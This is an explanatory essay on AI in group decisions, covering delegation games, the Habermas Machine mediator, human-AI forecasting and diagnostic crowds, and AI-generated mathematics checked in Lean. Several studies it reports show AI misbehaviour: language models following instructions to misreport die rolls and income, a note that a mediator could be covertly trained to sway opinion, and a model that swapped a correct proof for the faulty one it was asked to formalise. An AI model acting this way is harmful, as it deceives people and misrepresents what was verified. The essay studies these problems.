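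The design of the agents helps explain the scatter. Each participant set an opening payment and a list of responses to the others' average payment in the previous round. They could also have the agent switch to a second list once the pool reached a certain size. Suppose three agents start with 2 coins and then match the others' average, rounded to the nearest coin, while the fourth always pays 1. For each of the three, the others' average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so they keep paying 2. The group pays 7 coins a round and finishes with 70.

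People watching this game would see only 56 coins in the pool after eight rounds. Even if the fourth player kept paying 1, the other three could still reach 80 by paying nearly the maximum in the last two rounds. They would keep about 17 coins each, more than the 12 they could expect if they stopped paying. Their agents can't do this because the settings don't include the number of rounds left. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the agents' crude design, and a program that could count the remaining rounds might do better.

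Delegation had a clearer advantage after a failure. People whose agents had missed the target programmed them to be more generous in the second game, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate decide more calmly, or treat a low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal. Participants could also see how the others had programmed their agents, which may have made it easier to forgive them. But the comparison rests on very few groups, since only seven of those playing for themselves failed in the first game.

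Giving people more choices may also have reduced resentment when they played for themselves. Someone who wants to pay less than a fair share can then pay 1 coin instead of 0, which probably provokes the others less.

With three choices, the delegating groups' average payment fell from about 92 coins in the first game to about 80 in the second, so reprogramming brought payments closer to the target. The towns could use this learning because they face a drought most summers and can adjust their delegates between droughts. It would be much less useful for a climate threshold that the world can cross only once.

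### Vague instructions and dishonest reports

Participants in these games had to set each payment their agent would make. In practice, people may give a delegate a vaguer goal and let it decide how to achieve it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating in this way makes people more willing to cheat.

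In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it. The researchers counted people who delegated as honest only if they told the program to report every roll accurately, chose fully accurate examples, or set its goal entirely to accuracy.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
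|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people produced nearly the same figures, even though participants in the delegation conditions could choose to report the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make people more comfortable with cheating, because somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out a lie such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".

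The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who chose a setting near that end out of caution or confusion counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents to. When the instructions called for full cheating, language models complied about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for human agents, even though the researchers paid the human agents to follow instructions.

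A fourth study used a task closer to sharing a public cost. Participants earned money and had to declare it, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed about a quarter of the instructions to declare nothing, and the models followed about 60 per cent. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more, by declaring 83 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

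The researchers then added warnings for the models, either in the general instructions that govern a model's behaviour or at the end of the person's message. Some warnings reminded the model that dishonesty is unfair, and others forbade it to misreport the die rolls. The ban worked best at the end of the person's message. In the die task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the warnings, but the other three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) still usually cheated unless they received this one. Such a ban is hard to use widely because somebody has to write one for each task. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The finding that people cheat more when they delegate by setting a vague goal doesn't depend on any particular model.

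In the collective-risk games, by contrast, people mostly sent cooperative agents. That may be because a selfish agent could ruin the chances of the whole group, including its owner, whereas inflating a die roll hurt no other player. On the river, the temptation would probably be closer to that in the tax task. A councillor unwilling to write "report a fifth less than the meter shows" might well tell the town's delegate to "get us the most water you can".

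### Language models without a human behind them

The models in those dishonesty experiments followed instructions from people who stood to gain. Other researchers have had language models play games of shared cost without representing anyone, which shows how the models tend to play by default.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project. The game multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. If all seven contributed everything, each would get 32 tokens, but a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Each copy therefore earned the most by free-riding, whatever the others did. The copies could also choose to join a group whose members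 could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

Some "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, free-rode heavily. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69 per cent of its contributions were 5 tokens or less. The four ordinary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never contributed as little as 5. In their recorded reasoning, groups that cooperated more over time gave more arguments about the common good, while those that cooperated less gave more about maximising their own payoff.

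These results do not establish that reasoning makes a model selfish. At its medium setting, o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, never free-rode by this measure, though it settled at about 11 tokens. All the reasoning models came from one company, and the researchers could afford only a single run for two of them. They also gave the models no goal, so a model that interpreted the exercise as a test of game theory had some reason to free-ride. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the specific figures are a poor guide to current systems.

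In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma, with six players and a target of 120, as in the Brussels experiment. They varied the risk from zero to certainty. A player who cares only about average winnings should pay nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent. Above that, the group does best by paying exactly the target, for example 20 coins each.

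| Model | Average paid at zero risk, out of 40 | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

Four of the five models paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Caution can't explain paying at zero risk, though a very cautious player might pay 20 coins to avoid a 10 per cent risk. People in Milinski's original experiment did respond to the level of risk, with half of the groups reaching the target at 90 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

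The success rates are a poor measure of how well the models played. All-Gemini and all-Grok groups reached the target in every game, but the Grok groups kept paying long afterward and ended up with far fewer coins. Qwen usually paid 2 coins a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, so its groups paid nearly the full cost and just missed the target. This habit could also make groups with other models fail. When one Qwen joined five Geminis, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

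A buyer who judges a delegate by its winnings may also choose badly. Whoever contributes less in a collective-risk game finishes ahead of the rest of the group, even if the whole group does badly as a result. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tended to copy whichever model had earned more, and this process favoured Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk, single-model groups would reach the target in 47 per cent of games if the model were chosen this way, compared with 76 per cent if each of the five models were equally likely. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, the process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. So if the three towns copied whichever delegate did best among them, they might end up with one that does well mainly by letting the others contribute.

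The researchers also gave the models a goal, telling them that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, this cut Claude's average payment from about 21 coins to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. But both still paid about 20 coins at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded clearly to the size of the risk, paying about 8 coins at 10 per cent and 20 at 90. Grok still paid almost 37 coins at zero risk.

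When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified whether paying or keeping the coins would earn more on average, and their answers changed with the risk. But the amounts the models paid hardly changed in the games where the researchers asked these questions, none of which stated a goal. The researchers tested only one wording of the stated goal, with ten games for each condition, and another wording might work better. They also didn't show the models the running total, so some of the overpayment may have come from arithmetic errors.

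The researchers set this goal, and no person stood to gain or lose by how the model played. Even so, the results differ from those of the dishonesty experiments, where models nearly always obeyed a person who asked them to cheat fully on die rolls. That instruction only required reporting a six each time. "Maximise my payoff" requires the model to work out what to do from the risk and the other players' behaviour, and several of these models mostly defaulted to paying an equal share. A person who gives a delegate only a general aim may therefore be leaving more of the decision to the model's default behaviour than they realise.

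## Experiments on AI mediators and mixed human-AI crowds

An artificial delegate acts for one person, but a mediator has to find something the whole group can accept. A mediator for the three towns on the river might collect views from each and draft a statement on which town gets water first. When a question has a right answer, as the forecast does, people and machines can answer it separately and a formula can combine their answers. Researchers have tested both arrangements.

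### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they debated under ideal conditions.

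A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A language model then drafts 16 statements that might express what the group has in common. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts. The program counts the predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winning draft. It repeats this process to get several winners.

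The people then rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The first model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which go through the same predicted election and then a real one. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The program counts rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose seven of nine people prefer draft A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. The method in effect ignores the narrowest of these majorities and picks A. It can't settle the three towns' dispute, because their majorities are all the same size, two to one. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts.

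### What happened to people's opinions

To compare the program with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who got some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the program's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The program's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

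The program did only modestly better than amateur mediators. The comparison left out the round of criticism, so it tested only the first half of the process. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more than this result, since the program needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

In the main experiments, opinions within groups also moved closer together. Agreement was measured as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. This is equivalent to about one person in 25 switching to the larger side, since each switch changes both percentages. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

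Separate groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such effect. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement in groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement. The movement may therefore come from a good statement of common ground, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Between 64 and 68 per cent of people preferred the revised statement to the first, and groups ranked revisions higher when the program had been given their criticisms than when it hadn't. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29 per cent of members. A measure based on wording gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

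The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
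| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions also left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and depends on them already knowing enough. If all three towns believe a false rumour about the reservoir, the program may well include it in their common statement.

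Other researchers have since tested AI mediation in different settings. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator and none, and its title gives the main result. The human mediators were again amateurs, recruited online, and the buyer in each dispute was an AI system, so a mediator could regulate only the seller's emotions. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. It separately varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their views. The British experiments couldn't do this because their program only helped combine views.

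### Who asks, who drafts and who ratifies

Participants in the British experiments controlled some steps and had no say in others.

| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | A language model, which wrote 10,000 from 175 examples, and the researchers, who wrote the examples and vetted the results |
| Drafting the statements | The first model |
| Deciding which drafts people saw | The second model, under a counting rule the researchers chose |
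| Choosing among those drafts | The participants |
| Asking for changes | The participants, once per question |

The second model may matter more than the one that writes the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute the groups' high endorsement mostly to the simulated election. If the model misreads someone's opinion, it in effect fills in that person's ballot wrongly. The person can object to the winning draft but never sees the losing ones, and so can't ask for one of them instead.

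Choosing the rule for combining people's scores is another source of power. Suppose four people would score draft X 9 out of 10 and a fifth would score it 1, while all five would give draft Y a 6. X wins under a rule that maximises the average (7.4 against 6), but Y wins under one that protects the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule. Whoever runs the mediator can switch between them, probably without the participants noticing.

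Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the researchers' control of the agenda. The example questions asked whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, and he notes that the list could have included regulating big technology companies instead. The researchers also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, without publishing a definition of "offensive". He concedes that this is a fault of the experiments more than of the tool, because a group could use the tool on questions it chose itself.

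His objection to the participants' role is harder to answer. They write and rank alone, and never have to reply to each other's arguments. This spares shy people from loud ones, but participants then learn about each other's reasons mainly through the machine's drafts. That matters because, in the experiments, people changed their positions after reading the drafts but not after reading the raw opinions.

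Critics also dispute the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that Habermas never made consensus the aim of debate. For Habermas, a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but it may still end without one. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine cannot end by reporting that the positions are irreconcilable. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but a program rewarded for endorsement can also be rewarded for vague statements. All three towns could endorse "everyone should share the burden of the drought fairly" and still not know whose pumps to turn off.

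Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. To have that capacity, the towns would need someone who could check the predicted ballots and explain the choice of counting rule.

### A mediator that persuades

A person or program that writes what everybody reads is well placed to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested how strong this influence can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised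 for hours and could win £1,000.

The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that support this, in which fact-rich messages persuaded people and larger models or personal tailoring added less. However, another team found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked considerably better, so the evidence on tailoring conflicts.

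The Habermas Machine has less opportunity to persuade than a chatbot does, since it writes statements of about 126 words and can't reply to people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also checked whether groups in the assembly had moved towards whichever side the program's statements favoured, and found no significant link, though the estimate was in that direction. This gives some reassurance about accidental bias, but little about a mediator deliberately trained to favour one side. Such a mediator would be hard to detect because everyone expects opinions to move during mediation. The towns could guard against it by giving the same opinions to a second mediator from another supplier and publishing the losing drafts.

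### Agents that deliberate for their users

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator for human participants. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents replace the participants too. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it has enough information about. There it writes an opinion for her, ranks the proposed group statements, and may propose a statement of its own. She may not know the debate is happening. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

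Low and colleagues found that the agents' opinions within a debate were rather similar in meaning. On a scale where 1 is the highest similarity, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is ...". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747), and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive ones. This suggests that the opinions reflected the models' habits rather than the users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

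Users who delegate to these agents can edit the notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Correcting the notes does not change past opinions, so users with more active agents have more to go back and fix.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method produced statements that agents recognised as close to their views, but the judges gave these only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether agents would recognise those specific statements as their own, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.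 Still, the results fit the suspicion that it is easier to agree on vague statements.

In a dispute about aims, similar opinions misrepresent the people behind them. In a question of fact, they waste the crowd. Suppose many forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging n of them is then only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

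n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth about two.

### Why a weaker source can improve a panel

If three language models each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly but all fail on the same 20, a vote among them also gets 80 right. If three doctors each get 70 right and make their errors independently, a vote among them gets about 78 right. A vote among one of the models and two of the doctors gets about 83 right, provided the doctors' errors are also independent of the model's.

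| Panel of three, by majority vote | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Three models with identical errors | 80 |
| Three doctors with independent errors | 78 |
| One model and two doctors | 83 |

In this invented example, the two doctors outvote the model when they agree against it. They are both right in about 10 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong, and both wrong in about 7 of the 80 it gets right, so the panel gets about 3 more cases right than the model alone. If the model were right in 90 of 100 cases, the doctors would correct about 5 errors but introduce about 8, and patients would be better off with the model alone.

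That calculation assumes a yes-or-no diagnosis, where two doctors who are both wrong must agree. When there are hundreds of possible diseases, two wrong doctors will usually name different ones, so the correct diagnosis tends to get more votes than any wrong one. If the doctors never made the same mistake, and the panel followed the model whenever all three disagreed, the doctors would never outvote the model when it was right, and the panel would get 90 right.

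In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled physicians' and language models' diagnoses of written medical cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because the physicians and models made different kinds of errors and could correct each other. An earlier study, *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), pooled only models' diagnoses, using 200 such cases. Written cases make both physicians and models look more accurate than they would be with real patients, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

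These groups gained more than the pairs in most advice experiments, where a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One likely reason is that people see the AI's advice before making their final judgment, which makes their errors more like the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours combining independent human and AI judgments.

People share errors even without AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Simulated committees of these participants, deciding by majority vote, were right 70.5 per cent of the time, but would have reached 75.6 per cent if their members' errors had been independent. A shared AI doesn't always make this worse. When participants had an AI's help during the diagnosis, a score for how many errors they shared fell from 47 to 26, though some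 of that fall may be because they made fewer errors overall.

A group can also talk before it decides. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 students, who worked either alone or in teams of four. A simulated AI gave everyone the same advice, which was right on 13 puzzles (68 per cent). Students who worked alone with the AI got 69 per cent right, hardly more than the AI. Teams that saw the advice before talking got 79 per cent, and teams that talked first got 75 per cent. Teams were also less likely than students working alone to accept the AI's wrong advice.

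The experiment had so few teams that the teams' lead over the AI could be due to chance. It also can't show whether it is better to consult the AI before or after talking, because the teams that saw the advice first had two minutes to discuss it and the others had only one.

### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is a good test of mixed crowds because everyone makes a prediction before the outcome is known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that people still forecast better than AI models. It projected that AI systems could overtake its community of forecasters by April and its professionals by the middle of 2027.

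In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Some of the strongest systems are themselves crowds, in which models from several companies investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer.

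One season's ranking is limited evidence because, with luck involved, the winner may not be the best forecaster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster nevertheless changed his mind about AI within a year. He had thought human judgment was indispensable, but came to see it partly as a substitute for analysis that people don't have time to do. For one question, for example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

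The Cup ranks its entrants separately, so it can't show whether adding people to an AI forecast still improves it. That depends on how much less accurate the people are and how similar their errors are. If a program's typical error is a, a person's is b, and neither is consistently too high or too low, the typical error of their average is

½√(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Suppose the program's forecasts of the river level are typically off by 3 centimetres and the hydrologist's by 4. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically off by 2.5, so she helps even though she is the weaker forecaster. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by 3.3, and the towns would do better using the program alone. With independent errors, a person whose typical error is up to 73 per cent larger than the program's can still improve a simple average. At a correlation of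 0.8, the limit is about 11 per cent.

Giving the weaker forecaster less weight makes harm less likely but also shrinks the benefit. Top human forecasters are now about as accurate as the best systems on ordinary questions, so adding their forecasts probably still helps a little. Adding those of an average member of the public may well make the combined forecast worse. The benefit is also likely to shrink as more forecasters use AI for their research, because their errors will then resemble the machine's. Telling the Future says the best forecasters already use AI this way.

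People may have more to add on conditional questions, such as whether the fish would survive if the towns cut their pumping by a fifth. A council needs such forecasts to choose between policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters, but were waiting for a new benchmark to measure the gap. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because the towns will only see what happens under the policy they choose.

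## Chess, mathematics and science: how the human share has changed

AI forecasters overtook most human ones so quickly that there is little record of what people added along the way. The record is longer in chess, where people have teamed up with programs since the 1990s and every game ends in an undisputed result.

### Chess partners

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, but it is plausible that a shared tool helps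 the weaker player more.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting their programs to look deeply into the positions that mattered, which he thought made up for weaker chess and less computing power. People often repeat this story, but it has rarely been tested.

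The human partner's usefulness depended on how strong the programs were. Chess ratings predict scores, and the stronger side's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap between the two ratings. In 2005 the best programs on ordinary computers were roughly level with the world's best players, so a grandmaster who disagreed with the program was often right. The best programs are now perhaps 800 points ahead of the best person, who could expect about one point from a hundred games. (The comparison is loose, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.) A player who overrules a program like that is in the position of the hydrologist with the 98 per cent forecaster, and will mostly replace good moves with worse ones.

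Nobody knows exactly when human help stopped making chess programs stronger. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a freestyle event in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Those totals don't show which did better per game, but the teams were evidently still competitive. Programs have improved a lot since, so the change probably came in the later 2010s, at least in games at normal speed. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws, so the results can hardly show whether the players still contribute anything.

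Chess is a limited model for other work because its aim is fixed, so nobody has to decide what checkmate is worth or who should bear the burden of it. A program can also play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, while the three towns get only one summer a year. People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them because they had never needed the moves for anything outside the game, whereas a treatment for a disease is useful whether a person or a machine finds it. Mathematicians disagree about whether their subject is more like chess or the search for treatments.

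### Who chose, who found and who checked

*The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a practical guide to AI for researchers, advised treating AI as "the copilot, not the pilot". In the same spirit, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, described a Google workbench where a mathematician directs AI agents that search the literature, run calculations, try to prove theorems and help develop ideas. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems, find new directions and discover papers they had overlooked.

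The system also scored 48 per cent, a record as of May 2026, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. But much of research consists of working out what to ask, and benchmark problems are already fully stated, so the score was never the best reason for a mathematician to want the workbench.

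OpenAI went further towards delegation. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) states that the company's model generated the arguments, and that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. The staff declined to claim authorship because that would misrepresent what the model had done.

The ten results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the rules. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone also has to check whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by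 the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Its writer asked for a test on a list of problems fixed in advance. A month later there was one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems that Bloom had picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra managed 3 per cent, which is two problems.

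Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the list, showed 17 of the 68 problems solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier low score, because the page counts any solution by anyone, at any cost. It still suggests that AI improved quickly, since Bloom had estimated in the summer that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

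The same unreleased model was behind OpenAI's most famous claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for nearly a century mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI began work on the problem on 1 September 2026 because of a false rumour that someone else had solved two of the Clay problems, and on 8 September it announced a proof that blow-up can happen. According to the company's figures, collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and a second model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

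On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that nearly all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

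| Work | Who chose the problems | Who found the proofs | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | The mathematicians using it | Mathematicians and AI agents together | Presumably the same mathematicians |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | OpenAI | A model | Lean, with OpenAI's staff answering for correctness |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September | Bloom | AI systems working alone | Software, using statements from a shared library or ones that Bloom had approved |
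| Navier–Stokes, September | The Clay Institute listed it and OpenAI picked it | About 10,000 agents | Lean, after a second model's translation, and then outside mathematicians |
| 722 manuscripts, October | OpenAI | One model, mostly from one prompt per result | Lean for many of them, and otherwise whoever reads them |

Choosing a problem can involve very different amounts of work. Bloom read through hundreds of problems and judged each one. Somebody who feeds 4,000 problems to a model has also chosen them, but in a much weaker sense.

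### What a Lean proof guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is almost certainly true, but the accompanying paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the school-algebra claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write a faulty proof of it in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted it, and a user who didn't check further would have thought that the faulty argument had passed.

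Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One inequality in OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest inequality in the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof is slightly different. They claim only that the Lean proof can't verify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

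They also prove that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is even harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. They used GPT-6 Astra to find the mismatched inequality.

A mistake in the statement is more serious than a mismatch in the proof, because the kernel then certifies an answer to the wrong question. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. Two AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. Formal Conjectures, a library of 3,604 statements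 that supplied most of the Erdős benchmark, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

Even a few faulty statements can distort a count of solved problems, because a wrong statement is often much easier to prove. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open problems are misstated, and a model proves 80 per cent of those but only 3 per cent of the rest. It will have proved about 40 misstated problems and 28 or 29 correctly stated ones, and the kernel will have accepted all the proofs.

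People can find such mistakes without reading the whole proof, by concentrating on the theorem and the definitions it relies on. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well AI can do this checking, gives the example of a project on Brownian motion (a kind of random movement). The project's main theorem depends on 227 pieces of Lean code, and a program picked out 14 of them for checking against their mathematical meaning. The paper also mentions an OpenAI manuscript whose result is about a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version leaves out the condition that the object is two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes, so a careful reader could find it.

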